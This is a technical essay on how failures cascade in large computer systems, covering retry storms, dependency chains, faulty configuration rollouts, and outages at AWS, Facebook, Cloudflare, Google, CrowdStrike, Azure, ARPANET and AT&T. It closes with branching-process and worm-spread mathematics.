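Operators usually respond to a metastable failure by shedding load, as they did in over half of the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied. This works even if nobody has identified the loop, but it is hard to know how much to shed. In the worked retry storm, cutting new requests from 30 to 25 a step would achieve nothing, although the server can process 35. While each request is sent twice, new requests have to fall below about 17 a step, which means refusing more than 40% of normal traffic. If operators wait until the queue has passed 280, they have to cut new requests below about 12 a step. Huang and colleagues report that this uncertainty led to long repairs and more drastic steps, such as restarting servers to empty their queues.

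Exponential backoff instead makes each client double its wait after every unanswered attempt. A client that gets no answer after four steps waits eight before the next attempt, then 16, then 32. Farahbakhsh and colleagues report that this removes the failure in their example, because retries eventually become rare enough for the server to catch up. The drawback is that a client whose request really was lost waits longer before trying again.

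The effect of backoff seems to depend heavily on how clients apply it. In the model, a single retrier represents all the clients and can lengthen the timeout for every request. When the queue holds 200 requests, the wait is just under six steps, so a shared timeout of eight steps stops new retries and brings the load back to 30. But if each new request starts again with a timeout of four steps, every request still goes out at least twice while the queue is above 140, so the load stays at 60 or more and the queue keeps growing. Longer gaps between later retries slow the growth but don't reverse it as long as new customers keep arriving at the same rate.

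Limiting retries, either per request or through a retry budget for all of a client's traffic, also reduces how much they multiply the load. Farahbakhsh and colleagues note that a finite number of retries doesn't by itself rule out metastable failure. With one retry allowed, the server in the example could still receive 60 requests a step.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer a third remedy, in which the server keeps first attempts and retries in separate queues and serves the first attempts first. After the five-step surge, 150 first attempts are waiting. Retries no longer delay them, so the server clears this backlog in 30 steps, at five a step. By then, it answers new requests long before the timeout, so they produce no retries. The 80 or so leftover retries take another 16 steps. The server refuses no customers, and nobody has to wait longer before retrying.

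This remedy works particularly well in the example because the server never loses a request. If the server had refused or dropped some first attempts, their retries would be the only copies left, and those retries would have to share five places a step until the traffic eased. Brooker, responding to the remedies that Bronson and colleagues proposed, had doubts about priorities in general because many systems have no clear order of importance among their requests, and where one exists, the business may not accept it. Brooker also dislikes policies that change during an overload, because a system that behaves differently in an emergency is harder to reason about.

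Putting first attempts ahead of retries avoids some of this, since nobody has to decide which customers matter more, but it requires a server that can identify retries. This is difficult with several layers. Of the 64 requests that reach the shop's database after one press of the "buy" button, the payment service would label 16 as first attempts, because it has no information about retries by the website and the browser. Only one is actually a first attempt, and to label the other 63 as retries, all three programs would have to pass the information along.

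## Dependencies: how one missing service stops many others

Retries multiply along the shop's chain of programs because each program depends on the next. Failures spread the other way, from a program to the ones that depend on it. If the database stops, the payment service can't record a charge and the website can't complete a sale, even though neither has a fault of its own.

AWS's *Availability*, a guide for customers who build on its services, distinguishes between hard and soft dependencies. A dependency is hard if an interruption in one system directly interrupts the other, and soft if the other can compensate. The shop's purchases have a hard dependency on the payment service. Suppose its product pages also show customer reviews from a separate service. If that service stops, the page can leave the space blank and people can still buy shoes, but only if a programmer has written code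 to handle this. Without that code, the page may wait for the reviews until the timeout and then show an error.

### How downtime adds up

A service works only when all its hard dependencies work. If they fail independently, the service's availability (the share of time it works) is the product of theirs. For ten hard dependencies, each available 99.99% of the time, that gives:

0.9999^10 ≈ 0.999, or 99.9%

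An availability of 99.99% allows about 52 minutes of downtime a year, while 99.9% allows about 8 hours 45 minutes. The service is therefore down roughly ten times as long as any one of its dependencies, even without faults of its own. The dependencies' outages are so short that they hardly ever overlap, so the downtime they cause is almost exactly their sum. In this example, overlaps would reduce the yearly total by about 14 seconds.

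*The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) gives Google's rule of thumb that each critical dependency should have one more nine of availability than the service that needs it. A service that aims for 99.99% should depend on services that offer 99.999%. Five such dependencies use up half its yearly allowance of downtime, and typical services have five to ten critical ones.

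The database is two steps from the shop's website, but it doesn't need an extra nine for each step. Treynor and colleagues also point out that a dependency shared by several services counts only once. If the ten dependencies in the example failed only when one database behind them all failed, the service would be down for 52 minutes a year instead of nearly nine hours. Simultaneous failures defeat the purpose of spare copies, but they reduce the total downtime of a service that needs all its dependencies. The drawback is that everything else that uses the database also stops during those 52 minutes.

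Multiplying the promised availabilities gives only a rough estimate. According to AWS's *Availability with dependencies*, a system built on two or three services that promise 99.99% can still reach 99.99% or more, because providers often do better than they promise. Yearly averages are also a poor guide to any particular year, because a very reliable service may run for years without a fault and then fail for most of a day.

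### Dependencies nobody meant to be hard

Programmers don't always know which of their dependencies are hard. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for hidden hard dependencies at Uber, which runs its ride and delivery business on more than 6,000 small services, ranked by importance. Uber used to keep enough servers in each of two regions to handle all its traffic, so about half were idle. To save money, it wanted to run less important services on the idle servers and shut those services down whenever a region failed at a busy time. This is safe only if the more important services can run without them.

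At Uber, two tools found 4,155 dependencies in which a service would fail if the company shut down a less important one. Some were accidental, and others came from a habit of passing every error on to the caller. The first tool monitored live traffic and flagged a pair of services if one consistently returned errors when the other failed. It found 3,041 of the dependencies, but it can't detect one until something fails. The second tool traced errors through the source code and found the other 1,114, some in code that rarely runs.

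In one week of 2025, about half of the 62 trillion requests between Uber's services went from a more important service to a less important one. That share overstates the problem, because about three-quarters of those requests went to test and other non-production copies, according to the paper's breakdown. Still, 164 of the unsafe dependencies were on such copies, so some production services could not function without them.

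A regional failure at Uber on 26 January 2026 lasted about 17 hours. Bansal and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at the company, report that the average availability of its core trip service in its 100 biggest cities stayed at 99.97%.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS rents out computing power from groups of data centres called regions. On the night of 19 October 2025, its region in Northern Virginia lost DynamoDB, a database that many customers and many of AWS's own services need. The outage affected Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat, among others, according to ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces how the failure spread from one service to the next, with times in Pacific Daylight Time.

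Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. Because those machines change constantly, AWS updates the DNS record automatically. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists the load balancers to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans. They run independently in separate parts of the region, so updates can continue if one fails.

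That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. Before starting, it had checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but it didn't check again. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began its usual clean-up, which deletes plans that are many generations old. At about the same moment, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which removed every address in the record and left the Enactors unable to apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. AWS ran spare Enactors to protect against another kind of failure, but this collision couldn't have happened with only one.

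| Link in the chain | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB's address record is empty | 11:48 PM | 2:25 AM |
| Dependent services can't open new connections to DynamoDB | 11:48 PM | 2:40 AM |
| Leases on physical servers lapse | 11:48 PM | 2:24 AM |
| The lease system is stuck under its backlog | 2:25 AM | 4:14 AM |
| Engineers restart parts of the lease system, and it renews the leases | 4:14 AM | 5:28 AM |
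| Network configuration reaches new machines late | 6:21 AM | 10:36 AM |
| Health checks flap and failover removes working capacity | 5:30 AM | 9:36 AM |
| AWS limits requests to start new machines | 4:14 AM | 1:50 PM |
| Customers have trouble starting containers (packaged programs) | 11:45 PM | 2:20 PM |

EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines (programs that behave like separate computers), holds a lease on each physical server. Its lease system checks every server every few minutes, and those checks need DynamoDB. When the checks failed, virtual machines that were already running kept working normally. But EC2 can't start a new one on a server whose lease has lapsed, so customers who asked for more machines got an "insufficient capacity" error even though physical servers were available.

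When DynamoDB came back, the lease system tried to renew the lapsed leases across the whole region. It had so many to renew that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. This was a metastable failure, because it continued after the database had recovered. AWS had no established procedure for it, and engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted some of the lease system's servers, which emptied their queues.

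EC2 could then start machines again, but each new machine needs a network configuration before it can communicate. The program that distributes these configurations had built up a backlog while the lease system was stuck, so many new machines started without a working connection.

Some of them were in AWS's load-balancing service. Its health checks began testing new machines before their network configuration had fully arrived, so a check could fail although the machine itself was healthy, and the next check could succeed. AWS removed machines from service and returned them again and again. (AWS dates the configuration delays from 6:21 AM, but some load balancers had connection errors from 5:30, so a few configurations were probably late before the general slowdown.)

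This switching overloaded the health-check system and delayed its tests. The delays triggered automatic failover, which took whole groups of working load balancers out of service. From 7:04 AM, failed health checks also caused AWS to shut down machines belonging to Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand, while EC2 still couldn't replace them normally. At 9:36 AM, engineers switched off the automatic failover, and the working load balancers returned to service.

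### Why the later links outlasted the first fault

Engineers restored the address record after 2 hours 37 minutes, but the event lasted 14 hours 32 minutes. A service that was down for the whole event would have used up more than 16 years of the downtime allowed by a 99.99% availability target.

The later failures lasted so long because each service had to catch up all at once, after its dependency returned, on work it normally does a little at a time. Much of that work also had to happen in sequence. EC2 couldn't start machines until the leases were back, and the network program couldn't configure machines until EC2 had started them. The limits that engineers imposed to protect the recovering services added more time, since customers' requests kept failing until AWS relaxed those limits.

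Repairing the address record sooner would probably have shortened the outage by much more than the time saved on the repair. The leases lapsed gradually over more than two and a half hours, so a repair in the first half hour would have left fewer to renew. The lease system might then have renewed them before the attempts timed out, and it would have passed a smaller backlog to the network program.

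The outage's effects lasted somewhat beyond AWS's official end time. Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large amounts of data, automatically replaces a machine when its login credentials expire. During the outage, those replacements had to wait for EC2, which left the affected customers' databases unavailable. AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 AM on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the first fault.

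For about an hour and a half, Redshift customers in every AWS region couldn't run queries with certain login credentials, because Redshift looked up their user groups through a service in Northern Virginia. AWS calls this a defect in Redshift. A European customer who had deliberately avoided the Virginia region would have had little chance of discovering this dependency beforehand.

### When repair tools need the broken service

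Two services have a circular dependency if each needs the other, either directly or through other services. Suppose the shop's staff log in to the database server with passwords stored in that same database. This can work for years, but if the database stops, nobody can log in to restart it.

AWS had a problem of this kind on 7 December 2021. Customers' applications run on its main network, while a separate internal network hosts monitoring, internal DNS, permission checks and parts of the EC2 control plane. AWS (2021) reports that at 7:30 AM Pacific time, an automatic attempt to add capacity to one service set off a surge of connections from programs on the internal network. The surge overwhelmed the devices that join the two networks. The resulting delays caused more connection attempts and retries, and a hidden fault kept the programs from backing off as AWS intended.

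The congestion also left the operators without the live monitoring data they needed to find its source. They turned to logs, noticed errors in internal DNS, and finished moving DNS traffic onto other paths at 9:28 AM. This helped several services but didn't end the congestion. The system for installing changes also ran on the internal network, which slowed further repairs. The network devices recovered fully at 2:22 PM, almost seven hours after the surge began.

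Customers also had trouble finding out what was wrong. AWS couldn't update its public status page until 8:22 AM because the page didn't switch properly to its standby region, and the system for opening support cases was impaired until the afternoon. AWS promised a new support system that would run in several regions. In the October 2025 outage, its Support Center did switch to another region as planned, but then it locked out legitimate customers. The Support Center relied on a subsystem for account data and was designed to skip it if a request failed. That night, the subsystem returned wrong answers instead of failing, so the Support Center didn't skip it.

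The October 2025 repair also involved a circular dependency, though a smaller one. Engineers had identified the DNS problem by 12:38 AM, but the outage had affected some of the tools they needed to fix it. A temporary fix at 1:15 AM restored those tools, which allowed further repairs.

### The Facebook outage of October 2021

In the December 2021 event, operators could still work remotely, although slowly and with poor information. Facebook's engineers lost the ability to work remotely in the outage of 4 October 2021. Facebook (2021) attributes that outage to a command run during routine maintenance of its backbone, the network that connects its data centres. The command was supposed to assess the backbone's available capacity, but it took down all the connections. An audit tool should have stopped the command but failed to because of a bug.

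Facebook ran DNS servers at smaller sites around the world to answer queries. If the servers at a site couldn't reach the data centres, they stopped advertising their location to the rest of the internet. This is sensible when one site has a bad connection, because other sites can answer instead. When the whole backbone went down, every site lost its connection to the data centres and stopped advertising at once, so nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they still worked.

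*Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* (Martinho and Strickx) describes the outage as seen from Cloudflare, which runs a public DNS service. The name facebook.com stopped working there at about 15:50 UTC and worked again at 21:20. Meanwhile, apps kept retrying and people kept reloading pages, so DNS services worldwide received 30 times as many queries as usual.

The engineers couldn't reach the data centres through the normal network, and the separate emergency network was down too. Many of their diagnostic tools needed DNS. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict security slowed both their entry and their work on the equipment. *Circular Dependencies Considered Harmful* (2021), a blog post about networks, repeats reports from Twitter that employees couldn't enter buildings because the doors couldn't contact the servers that check identity. Facebook's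 account mentions only the time needed to activate its secure access procedures, and the company considers better everyday security worth the slower recovery.

In *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, published in Communications of the ACM, security researcher Fred Cohen called the company negligent and argued that no single act should have such large consequences. His criticism seems fair when applied to the command that triggered the outage, since only one faulty audit tool protected the entire backbone. But a second check would have prevented only this trigger. The outage lasted for hours because the means of repair depended on the backbone and DNS, and another fault in either could have made repair just as difficult.

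Even after the backbone was working again, Facebook couldn't safely switch everything on at once. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or overwhelmed caches. Engineers increased the load gradually, as they had practised in drills that took whole regions offline, though they had never run a drill for losing the backbone.

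### Finding circular dependencies before an outage

Observing a running system reveals little about which other services it would need during a restart. *Managing Service Dependency for Cloud Reliability* (2022), which describes practice at Huawei Cloud, distinguishes the services needed to set up another service from those needed while it runs. Meta (2022), Facebook's parent company, similarly found that the dependencies that matter in recovery differ from those visible in normal traffic. Caches make dependencies harder to see, because a program with a stored answer can keep working for a while without the service that supplied it.

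Meta looks for these dependencies with a testing system called BellJar. It gives engineers machines with a working operating system but no access to any other Meta service. The engineers list the few services they are willing to assume are healthy, then try to start their own service by following its real recovery instructions. If it doesn't start, it needs something that isn't on the list. This is more practical than removing one dependency at a time, since nobody at Meta can name all the thousands of services that might matter.

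These tests have found unexpected dependencies. An upgrade of the Python programming language made recovery tools depend on obscure services. Permission checks made emergency tools depend on Meta's web front end, so a website failure could have disabled the tools for repairing it. DNS fails so rarely that engineers also tend to forget it is a remote service. Meta now runs BellJar tests on new versions before release, since an ordinary library update can add an unintended dependency.

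Meta has since tested its recovery by cutting the power to whole regions. It started with its newest and smallest regions, then moved on to large ones. It tried not to prepare a region just before a test, so that the test would resemble an unexpected power loss. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) explains why restarting a region is difficult. A group of control-plane services starts every other service in the region, and if the control-plane services depend on one another, none of them can start first. BellJar finds most of these circular dependencies, and a special recovery kit can start the control plane if engineers have missed one.

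Preparing for these tests also exposed a loop in the shutdown process. When a region loses power, the control plane sends services a signal to stop. The control plane received this signal too, and shut down before it had sent it to all the other services. Meta's engineers changed the control-plane services to ignore power-related shutdown signals. So far, the tests have mainly covered storage systems and databases, and Meta is still working towards cutting power to regions that are serving live user traffic.

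## Faulty updates and configuration sent to every machine

Large systems send out many things as widely as Meta's shutdown signal, which was meant for every service in a region. One is configuration, the data a running program reads to decide what to do, such as lists of addresses, limits on what each customer may use, and descriptions of the latest attacks. New versions of programs usually go out in stages over days or weeks, but configuration often reaches every machine within seconds or minutes.

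Operators have good reasons to send these changes quickly. A description of a new attack is most useful in the attack's first minutes. A customer's usage limit may apply worldwide, so every region needs the same figure. If some of the shop's web servers had yesterday's prices and others had today's, a shopper might see the price change on reloading the page.

But fast delivery defeats redundancy, because every copy receives the same fault at about the same time. If the shop's new price list has a missing entry that crashes the website program, the website goes down in every region that has the new list, which is called a common-cause failure.

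### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare's servers stand between websites and their visitors and filter out attacks. A machine-learning model scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot (an automated program). The model reads a file that lists the features (traits of a request) it uses. Cloudflare sends a new copy of this file to its whole network every few minutes because attackers change their tactics quickly (Cloudflare, 2025).

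A database query generates the file. At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on that database, as part of work to stop one user's bad query from affecting others. The change let users see a second set of tables, which hold the underlying data. The query looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying which set the table was in. This hadn't mattered while only one set was visible, but now the query returned duplicates, and the file grew to more than twice its usual size.

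The program that handles traffic reserves memory in advance for up to 200 features, which is faster than finding memory as it goes. It normally used about 60, so the limit looked generous. The new file exceeded it. The code that loaded the file assumed that loading would succeed, so the program crashed and visitors got error pages. (Twice 60 is only 120, so either the list of features more than tripled or the figure of 60 leaves some of them out.)

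The engineers were changing the database one part at a time. Every five minutes, the query ran on some part of it. The whole network received a bad file if that part had the new permissions and a good one if it did not, so websites failed, recovered and failed again. The gradual change gave no protection, because each bad file still went to the whole network, and it made the failure harder to diagnose.

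An internal fault doesn't usually come and go like this, but an attack can. Cloudflare's public status page, which runs entirely on other companies' systems, coincidentally went down at about the same time, leading some engineers to suspect that an attacker was targeting both. The first errors appeared at 11:28, and an automated test caught them three minutes later. The engineers weren't confident that the file was responsible until 13:37. By 14:30 they had stopped the production of new files and sent out an old one, and most traffic was flowing again. Then a backlog of login attempts, together with retries, overloaded the customers' control panel for another 50 minutes.

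Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of the traffic program at the time. The old version kept running after it read the bad file but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also turned away real people. Customers on the old version who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. Having two versions limited the damage but couldn't prevent it, because both read the same file.

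### New data and old code

Google Cloud had an outage on 12 June 2025 in Service Control, which checks customers' requests against policies and quotas. Google had installed new code for it region by region, without trouble. But the code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout.

At about 10:45 AM Pacific time, a policy change with blank fields entered the database. It was copied to every region within a few seconds, according to Google's report, which the software developer Willison (2025) quotes. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, ran the new code, and crashed when that code tried to use the missing data. The program crashed again when it restarted because the policy was still in the database. Customers' existing machines mostly kept working, according to BTW Media, but the tools for inspecting, changing and repairing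 them were widely impaired.

The staged rollout had covered everything except the part with the fault. Google says it should have put the new code behind a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on installed code for a few projects or one region at a time. In the copy of the report that Ventrata, a software company, posted for its customers, Google says a flag would have exposed the problem before it left the test environment. That seems a little overconfident, because the code crashed on blank fields and might have passed a test that used a policy with no blank fields.

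A similar mismatch caused the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside the operating system and receives frequent files describing what to look for. According to the company's root cause analysis, the format of one kind of file defined 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never read it. The July file required a specific value, so the software read past the end of its list of inputs and crashed Windows.

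CrowdStrike checked these files before release, but its validation program approved this one because it was also written on the assumption that the software supplied 21 inputs. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again on every restart before they could download a correction, and technicians had to delete the file by hand.

### The Azure maintenance error of July 2026

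An instruction can spread too widely, just as a file can. On 23 July 2026, the repair of a single optical device triggered an outage that cut off Microsoft's Azure cloud in the West US region from the outside world. *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026), a post on the software-failure blog Surfing Complexity, quotes Microsoft's final review of the incident.

Before a repair, an automated system identifies the devices the work will affect, so that Azure can move traffic off them. A defect in this system widened the list to every optical device on the connections out of one data centre. A safety check is meant to confirm that at least one of the data centre's two redundant paths to the wider network stays open, but it approved the work.

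The check failed because it tested each device separately. Suppose paths A and B have ten devices each. Every device on path A passes because path B would still be open if that device went out of service, and every device on path B passes because path A would still be open. All 20 results are correct, but taking out all 20 devices leaves no path. Microsoft's designers had never planned for a request that covered a whole data centre's devices. A crude limit on the number of devices in one request would probably have stopped it.

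Network World's *Microsoft's Californian outage*, which relies on Microsoft's preliminary review, describes a different order of events, in which the automation added the extra devices after the check. If the check had run too early, Microsoft could remedy the problem by running it again on the final list. But according to the later and fuller account, a second run would have approved the work too.

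The routes disappeared at 14:44 UTC. Physical links still looked healthy, and the symptoms resembled a routing problem between Azure and other companies' networks. Engineers stopped all physical work in the region, but they didn't link the outage to the repair, because its preparatory steps had failed and it never went ahead. An automated rollback system tried several times to restore the devices, but it needed the connection that was lost with the routes. Engineers began to reverse the change at 17:45, three hours into the outage, and finished at 18:26, according to the timeline in *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (Barua, 2026). The last affected Azure services recovered at 19:41.

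### Staged rollout in numbers

In a staged rollout, a few machines receive a change first, and the rest receive it only if no harm appears. Suppose a company with 100,000 machines is about to send out a faulty file whose harm shows after five minutes. If it sends the file to 1% of the machines first and waits ten minutes, only 1,000 machines have the file when the harm shows. If it sends the file to every machine within one minute, all 100,000 have it by then.

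Each wait between stages has to be longer than the time the harm takes to show. Suppose the company sends the file to 1% of its machines at the start, 10% after ten minutes, 50% after twenty and all of them after thirty, and stops as soon as it notices harm.

| Time until the harm shows | Machines exposed |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1,000 |
| 15 minutes | 10,000 |
| 25 minutes | 50,000 |
| more than 30 minutes | 100,000 |

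The company also has to notice the harm. If 1% of its machines fail completely, its overall error rate rises by only about one percentage point, which might look like normal variation. The company therefore has to compare error rates between machines that have the new file and those that don't.

That judgement went wrong in two Azure incidents in 2026. On 2 February, Microsoft ran an automated job to turn off anonymous access to certain storage accounts as a security measure. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) explains that faulty data made the job include accounts that need anonymous access so that new virtual machines can download small setup programs from them. The job went region by region, as it should have, but a defect in the health assessment that was supposed to halt it at signs of trouble let it continue across many regions in a short time. Microsoft disabled the job three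 and a quarter hours after customers first noticed problems.

On 30 September, Microsoft's staging of updates failed. The company had paused operating-system updates for a group of network gateways. When the pause expired, many updates that should have been staggered started close together, and the restarting gateways overloaded the service that supplies their configuration. Customers' gateways run in redundant pairs, and Microsoft updates one of a pair before the other. The health check marked the first gateway as ready before it had retrieved its configuration, so the update moved on to the second, leaving some customers with neither gateway working.

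### When the data can't wait

Security companies can object that their data is too urgent to release in stages. Cloudflare considers it critical to send out its bot file frequently and fast, and an attacker who learned that every new defence took half an hour to arrive would use that time to attack.

The stages can be much shorter than that. Cloudflare's servers handle traffic constantly, so a file that crashes them does so almost as soon as they load it. Sending the November file to 1% of servers for five minutes first would probably have exposed the fault, since an automated test detected the real outage after three minutes. With this stage added, bot data would always be five minutes older. That delay seems minor compared with three hours of error pages, though it would matter more to a company in the middle of a serious attack.

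Validation takes even less time. Cloudflare now plans to check the files it generates as strictly as it checks files from users. A test for size or duplicate rows would have stopped the November file, and a test for blank fields would have stopped Google's policy. Such tests only find the mistakes their programmers thought of, and CrowdStrike's validation program contained the same mistake it should have caught. It is safer to load each new file into the real program on a spare machine, with realistic traffic, and see whether the program keeps working. This takes seconds, and nobody has to predict the fault.

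A program can also protect itself by rejecting a file it can't use and keeping the last one that worked. In September, after about half an hour of failed attempts to get their configuration, the Azure gateways fell back on a stored copy and reconnected by themselves, well before engineers had found the cause. Cloudflare's customers would also have been far better off with an hour-old bot file than with their websites down. But if a file lists employees whose access a company has just withdrawn, going back to the previous version lets them in again. Somebody has to decide in advance, for each kind of data, whether an outage or an out-of-date answer is worse.

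Cloudflare also plans more global kill switches, which turn off a feature everywhere at once. A switch for bot scoring might have ended the outage soon after engineers identified the file, but it wouldn't have helped during the two hours they spent looking for the cause elsewhere. A kill switch also sends an instruction to every machine within seconds, so it needs at least as much testing as the data it protects against.

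### Defects that staging misses

The Microsoft 365 defect passed a staged rollout because the conditions that activated it came months later. The rarer such conditions are, the more likely a rollout is to miss the defect. Suppose a defect harms every machine, but only on a certain kind of day that comes about once in a hundred. The chance that such a day falls within a two-week rollout is:

1 − 0.99^14 ≈ 0.13, or 13%

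The rollout would miss the defect seven times in eight. Even a rollout of ten weeks would miss it about half the time.

A defect can also appear only in certain regions. On 24 April 2026, Azure customers in the East US region had trouble creating or changing virtual machines. A recent update had slowed the rebuilding of spare copies of a control-plane service, especially in the region's large zones (separate groups of data centres). Microsoft reports that the problem hadn't appeared in testing or in any other region that already had the update. Cautious engineers often update small regions first because a failure there does less harm, but this means that a defect that depends on size appears only when the update reaches the largest regions.

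The repair in East US was slow partly because Microsoft also rolled it out in stages. Engineers suspected the update by 13:40 UTC, a little over two hours into the incident, and started returning to the old version zone by zone. Within each zone, the system replaced one group of machines at a time to avoid disturbing the parts that still worked. One zone appeared to recover at 15:03 but became unstable again in the evening, when engineers found that some of its machines had never received the old version. The incident ended at 23:22, nearly ten hours after engineers had identified the likely cause.

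## When a fault spreads from machine to machine: the mathematics

In the update failures, a central system sent the fault to every machine. A fault can also spread without a central system if each machine passes it to its neighbours. Two well-known collapses happened this way, one in ARPANET, the predecessor of the internet, and one in the American telephone system.

### The ARPANET collapse of 1980

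On 27 October 1980 the ARPANET, a US research network, became unusable for several hours. Rosen (1981), in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols*, traces the collapse to one routine status report that had probably lost two bits.

The ARPANET's switching computers, or nodes, reported at least once a minute which neighbours they could reach and how long messages took. A node that received a new report sent it to all its neighbours, so each report normally reached the whole network in about a tenth of a second. To stop old reports from circulating, every node numbered its reports from 0 to 63 and then began again at 0. Other nodes accepted and passed on a report only if it was later than the last one they had from the same node.

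Because the numbers wrapped around from 63 to 0, a report counted as later than another if its number was up to 32 steps ahead. This rule works as long as all the reports in circulation have numbers close together. But a malfunctioning node seems to have damaged report 44 while resending it. In binary, 44 is 101100. Losing one 1 turns it into 101000, which is 40, and losing a second turns it into 001000, which is 8. Under the rule, 40 is later than 8 (32 steps ahead), 44 is later than 40 (4 steps), and 8 is later than 44 (28 steps, counting past 63). Every node therefore kept accepting 8, then 40, then 44, then 8 again, and sending each one to its neighbours. This left the nodes with so little memory and processing time that they missed the short messages that tested their lines, and they declared working lines dead.

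The reports carried a checksum, a number computed from the contents to detect damage in transit. But a node resending a report rebuilt it from a table in memory, and the designers had decided that checking the table at every use would take too much processing.

Restarting a node helped only until it rejoined the network, because its neighbours immediately sent it the three reports again. Restarting all the nodes at once would have ended the problem. Instead, engineers told every node to ignore reports from the node that had issued number 44, which was out of service anyway. They worked out this remedy within an hour but took several more hours to apply it, because they could control the unstaffed nodes only through the network itself.

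Rosen's team then changed the rule from "up to 32" to "fewer than 32", so that 40 no longer counts as later than 8. The new rule prevents this circle, but 10, 30 and 50 would still form one, and Rosen admits that the change can't rule out related problems.

### The AT&T collapse of 1990

On 15 January 1990, about half the long-distance calls on AT&T's network failed (Sims, 1990, *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance*). The disruption lasted nine hours and blocked more than 50 million calls, according to a student paper, *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995).

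*AT&T Crash Statement* (Kemp, 1990) reproduces the company's official report. A switch in New York had a minor hardware problem and stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it recovered. It sent a signal to the switches connected to it, and they marked it as out of service. When it was ready again, it simply began sending them calls, and each neighbour marked it as working when the first call arrived.

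A software flaw left the neighbour's processor vulnerable for several seconds while it made this change. If two more call messages arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other, they damaged some of its data, and the processor shut down to reset. Each switch had a backup processor, but it ran the same software, so another closely spaced pair could disable it too, cutting the switch off from the signalling network. When the switch recovered, it sent out calls that could trigger the same fault in its neighbours.

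AT&T had loaded the faulty code into all 114 of its switches in mid-December, according to *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990). The update was meant to help switches reach a backup signalling network faster. Engineers stabilised the system by suspending signalling traffic on the backup links, so fewer messages reached the vulnerable processors.

Burke instead says the failure began when a self-test found the New York switch close to its load limit. AT&T's version is probably more reliable, because the company had the switch's records and it reports that traffic was lighter than on a normal Monday. In both versions, the quick reset normally used to fix a faulty switch also spread the fault.

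### How many failures one failure causes

Suppose each failure directly causes R further failures on average. (This R is unrelated to the response time in the queueing formula.) The first failure causes R others, those cause R × R, and so on. The expected total is:

T = 1 + R + R² + R³ + …

Everything after the 1 is R times the whole sum, so T = 1 + R × T. If R is below 1, this gives:

T = 1 / (1 − R)

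Mathematicians call this a branching process. The formula has the same form as the one for delay in a queue and is just as sensitive near the limit.

| R | Expected total failures | Expected total if R rises by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.04 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.1 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 100 | no finite total |

Raising R from 0 to 0.5 adds one failure to the expected total, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds fifty. An engineer who connects a system slightly more tightly may therefore see no effect for years and then a very large one, depending on R's starting value.

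The average is also a poor description of a typical cascade. Suppose each failed machine has many neighbours, and each neighbour has a small, independent chance of failing as a result. When R is 0.99, 37% of initial failures cause no others, and the average of 100 comes from a small number of very long cascades.

When R is above 1, a failure can spread without limit, but it doesn't always. Under the same assumption, an initial failure has about an 18% chance of starting an endless cascade if R is 1.1, and about a 58% chance if R is 1.5. Most faults still die out when R is 1.1, so an operator could easily believe that R is below 1.

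In real systems, R rarely stays constant. In the overloaded pool of 100 servers, it rises as the cascade proceeds. If a fault can affect each machine only once, R falls as the cascade runs out of unaffected machines. The same model applies whether what spreads is resets, corrupted messages, or false statements that one AI agent adopts from another.

### Exponential growth and the Slammer worm

How fast a cascade grows depends on both R and the time each failure takes to cause the next. With R at 1.1 and one second between failures, the number of new failures doubles about every seven seconds, while with R at 2 and an hour between failures, it doubles every hour. Slowing the spread gives people time to act, but the cascade keeps growing until R falls below 1.

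The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself between database servers on 25 January 2003, grew extremely fast. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimate that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take a second. Starting from one machine, the number after t seconds is:

N = 2^(t/8.5)

This gives about 130 machines after one minute, nearly 18,000 after two, and 75,000 after two minutes and 18 seconds. Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 separate addresses of infected machines in the worm's first half hour and regard this as a minimum.

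The formula fails as the worm runs out of new victims. When half the vulnerable machines have it, half of the attempts that reach a vulnerable machine are wasted. Epidemiologists describe this with the logistic equation, in which K is the number of vulnerable machines and r is the initial growth rate:

growth per second = r × N × (1 − N/K)

If Slammer had followed this equation from a single machine, with K at 75,000, it would have infected 90% of vulnerable machines in about two minutes and 45 seconds. The measurements fit the equation very well at first, but growth slowed abruptly after about three minutes because the worm's traffic had filled many network connections. It still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, but by then almost every vulnerable machine was already infected.

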